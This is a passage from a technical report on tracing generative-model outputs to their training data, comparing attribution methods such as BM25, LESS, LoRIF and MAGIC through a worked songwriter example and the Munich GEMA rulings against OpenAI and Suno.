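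Some of that other material is probably common to many facts, because removing the examples that the log-odds versions chose also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8–15 points. When the fact was a birthplace, for example, some of these examples may have taught the model how to answer birthplace questions in general. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, so most of the effect was specific to them. But a deletion test that measured only those 50 facts would have counted the general examples as sources.

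Yu and colleagues also left out the markers around each answer. The model predicts these markers almost perfectly, and switching to log-odds without removing such tokens could make the results much worse.

### Gradients that follow the answer format

The look-alikes in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark share both their wording and their answer with the query. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied form and content separately. They took questions from five tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting the output of computer code. They then rewrote each set of questions in seven answer formats, which gave 35 datasets:

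- two kinds of yes-or-no answer (True/False and Yes/No)
- four kinds of multiple choice (A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4)
- JSON, a structured data format

For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that represent individual words, so that shared answer words couldn't drive the result. To compare datasets A and B, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples and corrected for noise:

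alignment = average cosine between A and B / √(c(A) × c(B))

Here c(A) is the average cosine between different examples within A. If the average cosine is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each, the alignment is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

Datasets with the same type of answer but different tasks had an alignment near 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different types of answer had an alignment near zero, about the same as datasets that shared neither. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining through later fine-tuning.

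The researchers found the same bias in the published results of LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to choose training examples for a target task. Its developers had said the gradients identify examples of the reasoning skills the task needs. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples with multiple-choice answers were 3.7 times as common among those LESS chose as in the available data.

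A high score in music could likewise reflect a genre's usual layout or instruments, or how the software encoded a track. However, it is uncertain how far the result carries over to music. The study's loss covered only the answer, which in many of the datasets was a single letter or word. A song's loss covers every note or audio token, so much more of its gradient could depend on the content. The alignment also describes whole datasets, so a query could still match its one true source more closely than anything else in the same format. The study also used plain cosines, and an inverse Hessian might give less weight to directions shared by everything in a format.

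Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English question-answering tasks, chose the format categories themselves, and had only one structured format. They also accept that training on examples in the right format often improves test scores. They dispute the claim that gradient similarity shows shared skills, not the usefulness of the selected data.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested look-alikes with the opposite content. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples, in which an assistant complies with a harmful request, among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then added roughly as many examples in which the assistant refuses such a request. The table shows how well each method ranked the unsafe examples, where 1 would mean they all came first.

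| Method (8-billion-parameter model) | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| GradCos | 0.567 | 0.442 |

The score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to detect unsafe content, barely changed (0.827 and 0.817). The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, and the attribution methods often confused the two.

### Why benchmarks disagree about BM25

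BM25 beats gradient methods in some tests and loses in others. This is mainly because the tests differ in how many rare words a query shares with its sources, and in whether a method is scored on finding those sources or on picking text that changes the model.

| Test | Measure | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented functions, no look-alikes | Average recall, before the repair | 1.00 | 0.76 |
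| FTRACE-TREX, as tested in *DATE-LM* | Labelled sources in the top 50 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Swapped answers in *DATE-LM* | Swapped examples in the top 50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| FTRACE-TREX, retraining | Fall in accuracy (points) | 15 | 46 |

Jiao and colleagues replaced one answer with another, such as Italy with Canada, in half of the relevant training examples, so that one example stated that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. They collected new questions that the model answered with the same swap, such as where Pietro Ferrero died, and tested whether each method could find the swapped examples. BM25 did poorly because the questions and the examples share few words. They then removed each method's ten top-ranked examples for each swap and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. The retrained model still gave the swapped answer 27% of the time when the examples removed were those ranked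 highest by BM25, and 1% of the time when they were those ranked highest by GradCos.

Another way this test favours gradient methods is that the model learned to write Canada for Italy from many examples, none of which mentions Ferrero. Finding these examples shows that a method can trace a shared pattern, which is different from tracing a distinctive passage to its one source.

RepSim's results vary even more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them, and checked how often the top-ranked example for a harmful output was harmful. RepSim was right about 97% of the time whether there were 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples. The accuracy of DataInf, an influence function method, fell from 92.5% to 52.5% to 7.3% as the number of harmless examples grew, and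 the last figure is about what guessing would achieve.

A harmful request is easy to tell from a question about recycling paper, so RepSim only had to find text of the same kind. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, the text most like the query was the wrong answer by design, and RepSim failed. RepSim is therefore better at recognising a type of text than at finding the source of a particular passage.

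Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure of influence functions:

- **Approximation:** the constant that analysts add to the Hessian can overwhelm it, so the inverse no longer discounts common material.
- **Convergence:** it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has settled enough for the formula to apply.
- **Parameters and behaviour:** fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe.

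The last argument is weak, because an influence score depends on the direction in which the parameters move as well as the distance.

Mistakes in the set-up can also look like failures of attribution. Many methods that follow a model through training assume plain gradient descent, although most developers use the AdamW optimizer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected this assumption in one such method. For GPT-2 at one learning rate, the correlation between the method's estimates and the measured effects of leaving examples out rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

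BM25's success with invented names doesn't carry over directly to the songwriter's melody, because it is a rare sequence of common intervals and contains nothing like a rare word.

### Checks with planted items

Results depend so much on the test that a published benchmark is a poor guide to how a method will do on another model and corpus. An analyst who can train a copy of the model can test the method directly by planting three kinds of item in its training data.

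Planting rare items in the training data tests whether the method finds a distinctive source. The analyst could compose 50 new melodies and put each in one track and two covers with different arrangements. The test should count only melodies that the trained model reproduces and that a copy trained without them doesn't. For each one, the method should rank the three tracks containing the melody above all other training data.

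Planting common items tests whether a method makes false accusations. The analyst puts each new pattern in several hundred otherwise unrelated tracks, none of which should stand out. The benchmarks above don't test this, because a method can score well on them by finding any example that shares the planted item. Some track will always come first by chance, so the analyst needs a threshold. One option is to record the gap between the top track and the next unrelated one for 100 common items, and use the value that only five of them exceed. The share of rare items whose gap exceeds that value is the method's detection rate at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

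Look-alikes test whether the method responds to form instead of content. For each rare melody, the analyst adds tracks with the same tempo, instruments and structure but a different tune. Some should be much shorter than the real sources, in case the method gives short tracks higher scores. If the look-alikes outrank the covers, a high score is not evidence about the melody.

The analyst should choose settings, such as the number of tokens to keep, on half of the planted items and test the method on the other half. The number of items also limits how precisely the test can measure the error rate. If a method makes no false accusations in 20 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). With 100 trials, the upper limit is about 3%.

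Planting patterns in 1, 3, 30 and 300 unrelated tracks can also show how many tracks must share a pattern before the method stops singling out a source. Repeating the test with the same numbers of copies of a single track would show whether the method distinguishes independent use from reposting. If the scores are the same in both series, the analyst still has to trace who copied whom.

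## What happens at the scale of full pretraining

Planting items and retraining works only when the model and its corpus are small. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. At that scale, gradient scores take a lot of computation, and unrelated documents have many more chances to score high by chance. Some outputs may also have no single source, which faster computers and less noisy scores wouldn't change.

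### Computing and storing billions of gradients

A gradient method needs a gradient for every training example, and computing them all takes about as much work as training on the corpus once. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. Unless the analyst stores the gradients, every new batch of queries requires the same work again. But one uncompressed gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, so storing them all requires heavy compression.

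For each token, a layer's gradient is a grid of products between two lists of numbers, the signals entering the layer and the gradients flowing back into it. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced, compresses the two lists before multiplying them, so it never forms the full grid. To compress an 8-billion-parameter gradient to about 4,000 numbers, ordinary random projection would need a 128-terabyte matrix, while LoGra's matrices take up about 1 gigabyte.

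LoRIF stores even less. If compression leaves a 32-by-32 grid of numbers for a layer, LoRIF approximates the grid as the product of one column and one row, so it stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. This loses detail, but a rough approximation of a larger grid gave better scores than a more precise version of a smaller one.

The largest run in *LoRIF* used Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning, each cut to at most 512 tokens. Building the index took 186–200 hours on two H200 processors. The index was 0.36–1.4 terabytes, depending on the settings.

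Fine-tuning data are a small fraction of what a model learns from. The 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B would make about 9 billion sequences of 512 tokens. At the same rates, indexing them for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 880,000 processor-hours, or five weeks on 1,000 processors. The index would need at least 850 terabytes, roughly ten times as much as TrackStar's index of web text. LoRIF scored 1,000 queries against the fine-tuning data in under four minutes, but scoring them against the pretraining data would take about six days. Few organizations could afford this apart from the companies that can train such a model.

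### What researchers have checked by retraining

Two newer methods make opposite trade-offs between compute and accuracy. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate a model's gradient scores. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly, but each query takes as much compute as three to five training runs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of MAGIC.

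| Method | Largest model | Data scored | Accuracy check at that size | Largest model checked by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion tokens | Inspection of top examples | GPT-2, 124 million |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million examples | One extra training step | GPT-2, 124 million |
| Influcoder | 4 billion | 800 examples | Agreement with the model's own gradient scores | None |
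| MAGIC | 7 billion | 130 million tokens | Retraining without the top 10% of tokens | The same 7-billion model |

All four rows describe either fine-tuning or a small sample of text. None of them covers the full pretraining corpus of a large model.

On GPT-2, LoRIF's predictions correlated at 0.34 with the results of retraining on random halves of the data, compared with 0.31 for LoGra. EK-FAC reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to score a batch of queries that LoRIF scored in five minutes. On the 70-billion-parameter model, one training step on LoRIF's top examples raised the probability of the model's answer by 0.26–0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra's. Another language model gave LoRIF's top example an average relevance rating of 2.9 out of 5, and many of the top matches therefore had little to do with the query.

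Influcoder ran 18 to 35 times as fast as LoGra. However, Kachler and colleagues' main accuracy figure compares each example's average score over all queries (its global influence), so an encoder could do well on it without finding the examples that matter for one particular output. In a more specific test, the methods had to find the training examples that state a given fact among 5,473 candidates. Influcoder's top 50 contained 46% of them, against 50% for LESS and 35% for BM25. Influcoder's accuracy also drops sharply on data unlike the examples it learned from, which could be a problem for unusual works.

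Another shortcut is to simplify the formula. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed LoRIF's Hessian correction and used only the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. Models trained without the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack.

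This result supports the scores of a group of almost 190,000 examples, but it is weak evidence about the top-ranked example. Reddy and colleagues argue that they don't need the Hessian because they only use the scores to rank examples. But the Hessian can change the ranking, as it did in the two-direction example. Leaving it out saves time but also removes the correction for common material.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

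To use MAGIC, the developer fixes the starting values and data order, then trains the model while saving enough information to recreate every step. The calculation then works backwards from the loss on the query. At each step, it finds how a small change in the weight of each example in that batch would have changed that loss. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all steps. The method doesn't require a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

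MAGIC's scores predict the results of retraining far better than those of other methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model without random 1% subsets of its data, and MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 400 times and found correlations of 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC's calculation from a few checkpoints, reached 0.39. When Quirke and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the tokens that MAGIC scored highest raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

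MAGIC also requires the model to change smoothly when the weights of the data change slightly, and many ordinary training set-ups don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to start scoring after the first few hundred steps, which leaves the data used in those steps without scores.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by measuring weighted combinations of queries. They used 50 backward passes, each paired with a forward pass, to estimate scores for 500 queries. On a language model with 92 million parameters, the estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.995 when each query had a separate pass. All 500 estimates are mixtures of the same 50 lists of scores, so the method can easily lose influence specific to one query.

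Even exact scores can badly underestimate the effect of copies. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. In the counting model, the scores of the three tracks with the songwriter's melody add up to 0.25, but removing all three lowers the log probability by 6.6. Tests that remove a random 1% of the catalogue would almost never reveal this error, because all three tracks are included only about once in a million draws. To measure the effect of a source with copies, the developer still has to retrain without the whole group.

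### More candidates and more accidental matches

Suppose the scores of unrelated documents follow a normal distribution, and the true source scores five standard deviations above their average. Among a million unrelated documents, we should expect about 0.3 to score higher than the source, so it probably ranks first. Among 9 billion, we should expect about 2,600 to score higher, so nobody would find the source by reading the top 100 results.

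Real scores probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored 5 million pretraining documents for two commercial models and found that the highest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are much more common. Some of those values reflect real influence, but an analyst can't assume that a score reflects influence just because it is far above the average.

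Searching fewer documents reduces accidental matches, but the smaller set may not contain the source. A random 1% of the songwriter's catalogue has a 97% chance of missing all three tracks with her melody. It would still contain about 50 tracks with her loop, so the search would probably return one of those or an unrelated track.

Filtering by similarity has a different weakness. It drops sources that look unlike the output. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to factual questions in documents in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. An English keyword search could have missed them.

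A filter can also make common material look rare. Suppose the analyst keeps the 100 tracks whose overall sound is closest to the generated song, and only one of them has the loop. That track will stand out, although 4,999 others in the catalogue have the same loop. A filter is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the analyst should then count how often the shared passage occurs in the full corpus. For text, infini-gram makes this count quick.

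Scoring a random sample of unfiltered documents also shows how high unrelated documents typically score. But a sample of 100,000 can't provide a reliable threshold for a corpus of billions, because the best accidental match in the corpus scores far higher than anything in the sample.

### Influence on facts and on reasoning

Ruis and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of output depend on particular documents more than others. They used EK-FAC on versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, with 40 reasoning questions, such as what the slope of a line is. They divided each score by the information content of the answer, so that long answers wouldn't appear to depend more on every document.

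Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different facts mostly depended on different documents. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. But for every slope question, the top 100 included at least one document that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation. The method for finding a slope is a common building block, and the model seems to have learned it from many examples.

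Weak influence can still be concentrated in a few documents. If the documents behind one answer have a total influence of 100 and the top document contributes 10, its share is 10%. If the documents behind another answer have a total influence of 10 and the top document contributes 2, it has less influence but a larger share, 20%. In the larger model, influence on reasoning was weaker than influence on facts but slightly more concentrated. The higher concentration may be noise, because the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was irrelevant to that question.

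The documents were also only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models might rely on rare documents outside it when they reason. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain many of the steps in the answers, in documents that didn't rank high. They tested the scores by retraining only on fine-tuning data, where removing the top-scored documents lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones did.

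### Images that don't need any one picture

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) found a way to test every source in a training set without retraining. They built most of their image generators from 22 smaller models, each trained on about half the data, and used each source to train a different combination of models. To remove a source, they switched off the models that had trained on it and generated the image again from the same random noise. This left at least one model that had trained on each of the other sources.

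The counterfactual radius, the largest change to an image from removing any one source, shrank as training sets grew from 256 images to more than 160,000. For some images, no removal made a visible difference. Only 14 of 3,731 images from a model of black-and-white digits stayed exactly the same whichever source was removed. Each source in that model was a group of about 300 training images. The study looked for such images only in that model, so it doesn't show how their share changes with the amount of data.

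Dai and Gifford suggest that such images might escape existing copyright standards, because the model didn't need access to any particular work. But an output can pass their test and still have one source. The songwriter's melody could pass, because the covers would still be in the training data after her track was removed.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues replaced the whole training set by training two image models on separate sets of faces. They then had both models generate images from the same random noise. With 100 or fewer images per set, each model reproduced its own training images. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble the closest training images. The researchers had filtered out duplicates, so the models must have learned the same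 features from different photographs.

A developer could use this idea to test for common building blocks by splitting the catalogue in two, keeping all works from each source in the same half, and training a model on each half. Both models should give the songwriter's loop a high probability, since each half would contain about 2,000 independent sources. Only one model should give her melody a high probability. A single pair of models could test every passage in the catalogue, although differences between training runs would add noise. A passage with just two independent sources would also be ambiguous, because there is a 50% chance that both sources would be in the same half.

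### Weak works in strong groups

A group of works can have a strong influence even if each member's influence is negligible, so these three studies from 2023 and 2024 don't show that attribution is impossible for large models. When Dai and Gifford removed all images of one digit, their model generated far fewer images of that digit, and retrained models showed a similar drop. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that removing the training images in a generated image's class changed that image's class 93% of the time, compared with 43% for removing a different class. Only four component models remained after each removal, so some of the changes may have come from weakening the generator.

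In later work with language models, Quirke and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues also found that removing groups of training data had large effects on the behaviour of retrained models. Both were fine-tuning experiments, so removing a group from a full pretraining corpus could have a different effect.

A model can learn most of its style from millions of works, each with little influence on most outputs, and still recite particular works verbatim. The model of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, for example, completed some passages word for word. Unlike the filtered face photographs, real corpora contain lyrics and articles that people have reposted many times.

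The answer can therefore differ between parts of the same output. The songwriter's melody has a single source, but attributing the loop to a single track is an error, even if that track has the highest score.

### What an outsider can do

Most people with a claim against a model's developer can't retrain the model or search its corpus, so what they can measure depends on what the developer has released.

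| Available to the outsider | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| Corpus, checkpoints and final weights | Counts, gradient scores and, with enough computing power, retraining |
| Final weights only | The probability of a passage, and gradient scores for works they supply |
| Corpus only | Matches, counts, dates and copies |
| Only the model's outputs | Similarity to public works, and how often a passage recurs |

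Quirke and colleagues point out that MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training, which the developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen don't provide. For these models, the two methods work only on fine-tuning that the analyst carries out. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to use existing checkpoints without retraining, but the method estimates influence on the model in general, so it can't trace a single output.

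EK-FAC and TrackStar can use the final weights alone, but an outsider without the corpus can rank only the works they supply. A high score for the songwriter's track wouldn't show that the model had trained on it, because the formula produces a score for any track, even one written after the model was trained.

With open weights, she could instead compare the probability the model assigns to her melody with the probabilities it assigns to 100 altered versions that fit the same chords. If hers is far more probable, the model may have learned it from her track or a copy. A conventional tune could also be more probable than its altered versions, so it would be useful to run the same test on a similar model whose training ended before her track came out.

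If a model's weights are closed, an open model is a poor substitute for it. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link insecure code in the fine-tuning data to a model's later harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 87% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60% of the time in a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. They also found that gradient patterns from one model didn't always carry over to another.

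With access only to outputs, the songwriter can prompt the model repeatedly, record how often her melody appears, and search public collections for earlier uses. This can show similarity and give a rough idea of rarity. To test dependence, she needs the developer's cooperation or a court order. She could start by asking for a list of every training item that contains the melody, with dates and copies, rather than the whole corpus. The developer could then measure how much less probable the melody becomes in a model trained without those items.

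## Reaching a judgement on a single output

Suppose the company that trained the music model agrees to help the songwriter find out where the generated chorus came from. The results below are invented, but researchers and musicologists already use the procedures.

### The songwriter's case from start to finish

Before searching, the analyst writes down exactly what to look for. The loop is C major, G major, A minor, F major, in any key, with one chord per bar. The melody is the full sequence of 16 notes with their lengths, also in any key. Writing these definitions first keeps the analyst from adjusting them later to get more or fewer matches.

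The analyst then searches the catalogue of a million tracks for both passages, dates the works that contain them, and groups the works that copied one another. For a baseline, the analyst takes 5,000 other 16-note passages from the catalogue and finds that 50 of them also occur in a track by an unrelated writer. About 1% of passages this long have a chance match, or fewer if some of the 50 are unnoticed copies.

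The analyst then computes influence scores, starting with the melody. To separate it from the rest of the generated song, the analyst replaces it with ten other tunes that fit the same chords. Each track's score for the melody is its score for the original song minus its average score for the ten altered versions. The analyst scores the loop the same way, replacing the chords instead. The analyst also scores 500 unrelated outputs to check whether the songwriter's track scores high on everything.

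Retraining the company's model would cost too much, so the analyst trains small models on a set of 100,000 tracks that includes the songwriter's, both covers and 500 tracks with the loop. The analyst trains ten models without her track and the covers, and ten without three random tracks. To test the loop, the analyst trains ten more without any of the tracks that contain it, and ten without the same number of random tracks.

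Finally, a musicologist who hasn't seen any of these results transcribes the two passages, compares them, and searches 200,000 older songs for both.

| Invented result | Loop | Melody |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks in the catalogue that contain it | 5,000 | 3 |
| Independent sources | 4,000 | 1 |
| Sources older than the songwriter's track | 2,600 | 0 |
| Her track's score for the passage, in standard deviations | 1.2 | 6.1 |
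| Her track's highest score on 500 unrelated outputs | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Fall in log probability without her track and the covers | 0.02 | 15 |
| Fall in log probability without any track that contains it | 3 | 15 |
| Matches among the musicologist's 200,000 older songs | 900 | 0 |

Both falls in log probability are relative to a random removal of the same size.

The loop is a common building block. More than 100,000 tracks score higher for it than hers. Removing her track makes no measurable difference, but removing every track with the loop does, so the model learned it from many works together.

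For the melody, a fall of 15 means the model's typical probability for each note drops from 57% to 22%. The standard error is about 0.5, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the fall.

The influence score alone would have been less convincing, because a track by an unrelated band with a similar guitar sound scored 5.5 for the melody, higher than one of the covers. The score also isn't independent of the match, since a track with the same notes as the output will usually score high however the tune arose.

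Small models exaggerate how much each track matters because they train on less data, so the analyst also checks the company's own model. That model gives the notes of the songwriter's melody a typical probability of 50%, compared with 21% for the ten replacement tunes. Small models that never trained on the melody predict it no better than the replacement tunes, so the company's model has probably learned it.

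The musicologist notices that the first six notes are a broken chord that appears in 40 of the older songs, which the other results do not show. The case therefore depends on the other ten notes and on the sequence as a whole. She also confirms that both tunes start at the same point in the bar and fall on the same chords.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the model learned the melody from her song. They don't show which of the three recordings it learned from, but that doesn't affect her claim as the writer of the tune. They don't support any claim by her to the loop. The measurements also can't determine whether the generated song infringes her copyright, which is a legal question.

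### Four possible results

Another passage could have given a different combination of rarity and dependence. Each combination can also arise by mistake.

| Result | What it supports | What could produce it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and dependent | The model learned the passage from this work or a copy of it | The search missed independent uses, or the small model relied on the work more than the full model does |
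| Rare but not dependent | The model can produce the passage without this work, so the match may be a coincidence | An altered copy stayed in the training data, or there were too few training runs to see the effect |
| Common, with dependence spread over many works | The passage is a common building block, and no single work is its source | The analyst described the passage too broadly, or counted copies as independent sources |
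| Frequent only because one work was copied | The passage is distinctive, however high the count | The analyst mistook independent works for copies because they sound alike |

The second result needs the most care because a single missed copy, such as a fan's upload with two notes changed, can produce it. The analyst should repeat the search with looser matching before concluding that the model doesn't depend on her song.

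Without retraining the model, an analyst will find it hard to distinguish the first result from the second. Distinguishing the third from the fourth requires dates and a history of copying, even with unlimited computing power.

### What musicologists and attribution researchers can learn from each other

Forensic musicologists measure how rare the shared material is, and courts infer copying from similarity and access. Attribution researchers estimate directly how much an output depends on training data, but their scores are of little use for judging rarity and can't be used to determine whether the law protects a passage.

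Evidence of access is less helpful when a model produced the song. In the dispute over "Shape of You", Ed Sheeran's defence was stronger because he had probably never heard the other song. A model trained on a million tracks has had access to all of them, so access doesn't single out any one songwriter, and a large catalogue contains more tunes that could match by chance. But analysts can test a model by retraining it without a particular song, which is impossible with a person.

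Musicologists could routinely state how many songs they searched. If an expert finds no earlier example of a musical feature in a fair sample of 200,000 songs from the genre, then the feature probably appears in fewer than 1 in 67,000 of the genre's songs (at 95% confidence). They could also run controls, such as comparing the disputed song with fifty others in the same style to learn how similar unrelated songs usually are.

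Attribution researchers could also use dates and writing credits, as musicologists do. Influence scores ignore both, so a cover can outrank the original, and the top five recordings in a ranked list can all be versions of one song without the list showing it. Grouping recordings by composition before reporting scores would fix this. Musicologists also expect opponents to check every example they cite. An attribution report should allow similar checks by naming the shared passage, the tracks that contain it, and the other works that could explain it.

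### GEMA v OpenAI and GEMA v Suno

A German court has ruled on whether a model's output came from particular songs. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in the Munich Regional Court on November 11, 2025. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* explains that both sides agreed the lyrics were in the training data, so access was not in dispute.

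The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's outputs and concluded that the model had memorized the lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court ruled out coincidence because the songs were complex and long.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a model that had never seen a lyric could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. It would get 50 words in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A repeated chorus should count only once, because a model can copy the repeat from its own earlier output.

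A long match isn't enough to show copying unless the matching material is also complex. The songwriter's loop might play for three minutes, but it only repeats the same four chords, so matching all of it is no better evidence of copying than matching the first four chords.

OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, as GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* confirms. The appeal was still open on August 19, 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described GEMA's second victory in the Regional Court.

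In that case, the court ruled on July 31, 2026, that the song generator Suno had infringed the rights in five songs, including "Forever Young" and "Rasputin", and in the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". LG München I (2026) again treats it as undisputed that the company had trained on the works. GEMA's staff and lawyers had given Suno the original lyrics, the title and a genre, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, and the outputs were recognisably the same songs.

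The judges listened to the recordings in court and read reports from both sides' experts. They ruled out coincidence because the outputs were long and complex and matched the originals extensively, even though the prompts didn't specify the music. Suno, which hadn't claimed coincidence, argued that lyrics largely determine a tune's rhythm and contour, and that the model had learned statistical patterns. The judges answered that the same words can be sung to completely different tunes.

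GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 times for the other songs, then submitted the most striking output for each. The judges reasoned that repeating a prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities. This is true, but choosing the most striking of many outputs raises the chance of an accidental resemblance, so GEMA's selection method deserves more scrutiny.

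Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had up to 352 to choose from for "Atemlos". If one in 1,000 settings of the lyrics happened to sound close enough to the original, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of 352 did. For "Mambo No. 5", with eight recordings, the chance would be 0.8%. The real rate of accidental resemblance is probably much lower for matches as extensive as these, and GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing outputs.

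A control experiment could settle the matter by giving the same prompts to a model that had never trained on these songs and counting how many outputs come equally close to the originals. This would also test Suno's argument about the lyrics. The court cited experiments by Roh and colleagues in which Suno produced music close to the original songs even from nonsense words that imitated the sound of the lyrics. But those words kept the rhymes and cadence of the lyrics, so the experiments don't rule out Suno's explanation.

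### Common material in the Suno ruling

Under the judgment, the simplest note sequences and familiar rhythms are common musical property that copyright doesn't protect, but a song made only of known elements can be original if its writer arranged them creatively.

Every section of "Forever Young" uses the chords C, G, A minor, F and G, which are the songwriter's loop with one chord added. The judges found originality mainly in how the melody develops over those chords. They also called the eight-bar progression unusual for the genre but did not say how many other songs used it, which a search of songs from the period could have shown.

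Dates also matter, because a later song can't show that an earlier one was unoriginal. Suno cited three other songs to dispute the originality of "Atemlos" (2013), but one of them came out in 2018. The judges rejected all three on musical grounds, because the songs approach the highest note less dramatically.

"Rasputin" shows why an analyst has to trace each passage separately. The judges found that part of its verse clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, but they protected "Rasputin" because its writers had joined the verse to a new chorus. If a model generated only that part of the verse, it could have learned the passage from any recording of the folk song, and removing "Rasputin" from training would then test the wrong source.

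For "Mambo No. 5", the judges set aside a riff from a 1949 recording as generic and based protection on the newer vocal part. Suno's expert had described the riff's octave bass as standard in Cuban piano music and had found a small degree of originality in the new melody.

The judges refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, but noted that an extremely short musical passage may require one. The songwriter's 16 notes are much closer to that than a whole song is. She could not use length to rule out coincidence as easily as GEMA did, so the counts and the retraining would matter more in her case.

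The Suno judgment was open to appeal, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The article also notes that the High Court of England and Wales reached a different conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in November 2025, finding that it does not store copies of its training images. The findings concern different models and don't directly contradict each other.

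### Royalties based on influence

A claim of copying requires an accurate answer about one output. A royalty system divides money across millions of outputs, so random errors partly cancel out and matter less. Systematic errors, such as those from global influence, don't cancel out.

Suppose a service pays €10 per generated song and divides the money among training tracks in proportion to their raw influence scores. Track A scores 6 on every song. Track B scores 3 and track C scores 1 on the first song, then B scores 0 and C scores 4 on the second. A earns €6 both times, and B and C split the remaining €4. Over a million songs, A earns €6 million regardless of what users ask for.

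Global influence accounted for up to 65% of the variation in the scores Han and colleagues computed for music models. Their deletion tests suggest that it has a real effect, so subtracting it entirely would be questionable. They want the levels of influence kept separate so that lawyers, economists and artists can discuss what each should be worth. One possibility is to pay for global influence from a fixed fund for training and divide the income from each song according to the remaining influence only.

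If a generated song consists mostly of a common four-chord loop, a royalty system based on accurate influence estimates would split most of the money among thousands of tracks. Copyright law wouldn't require payment for the loop, but the system could still reward it as a contribution to the model. The system's designers have to decide whether to pay for influence or only for distinctive content.

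### What attribution-based licences promise

STIM, the Swedish collecting society, already offers a licence that uses attribution. STIM divides the money for training equally among all licensed works. For generated music, it plans to pay according to which works influenced the output. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, it will instead divide the money according to how the service used the works as training data.

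The announcements make stronger claims than this. *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, from CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, states that the attribution company Sureel can trace each output back to the works that influenced it, which makes revenues auditable in real time.

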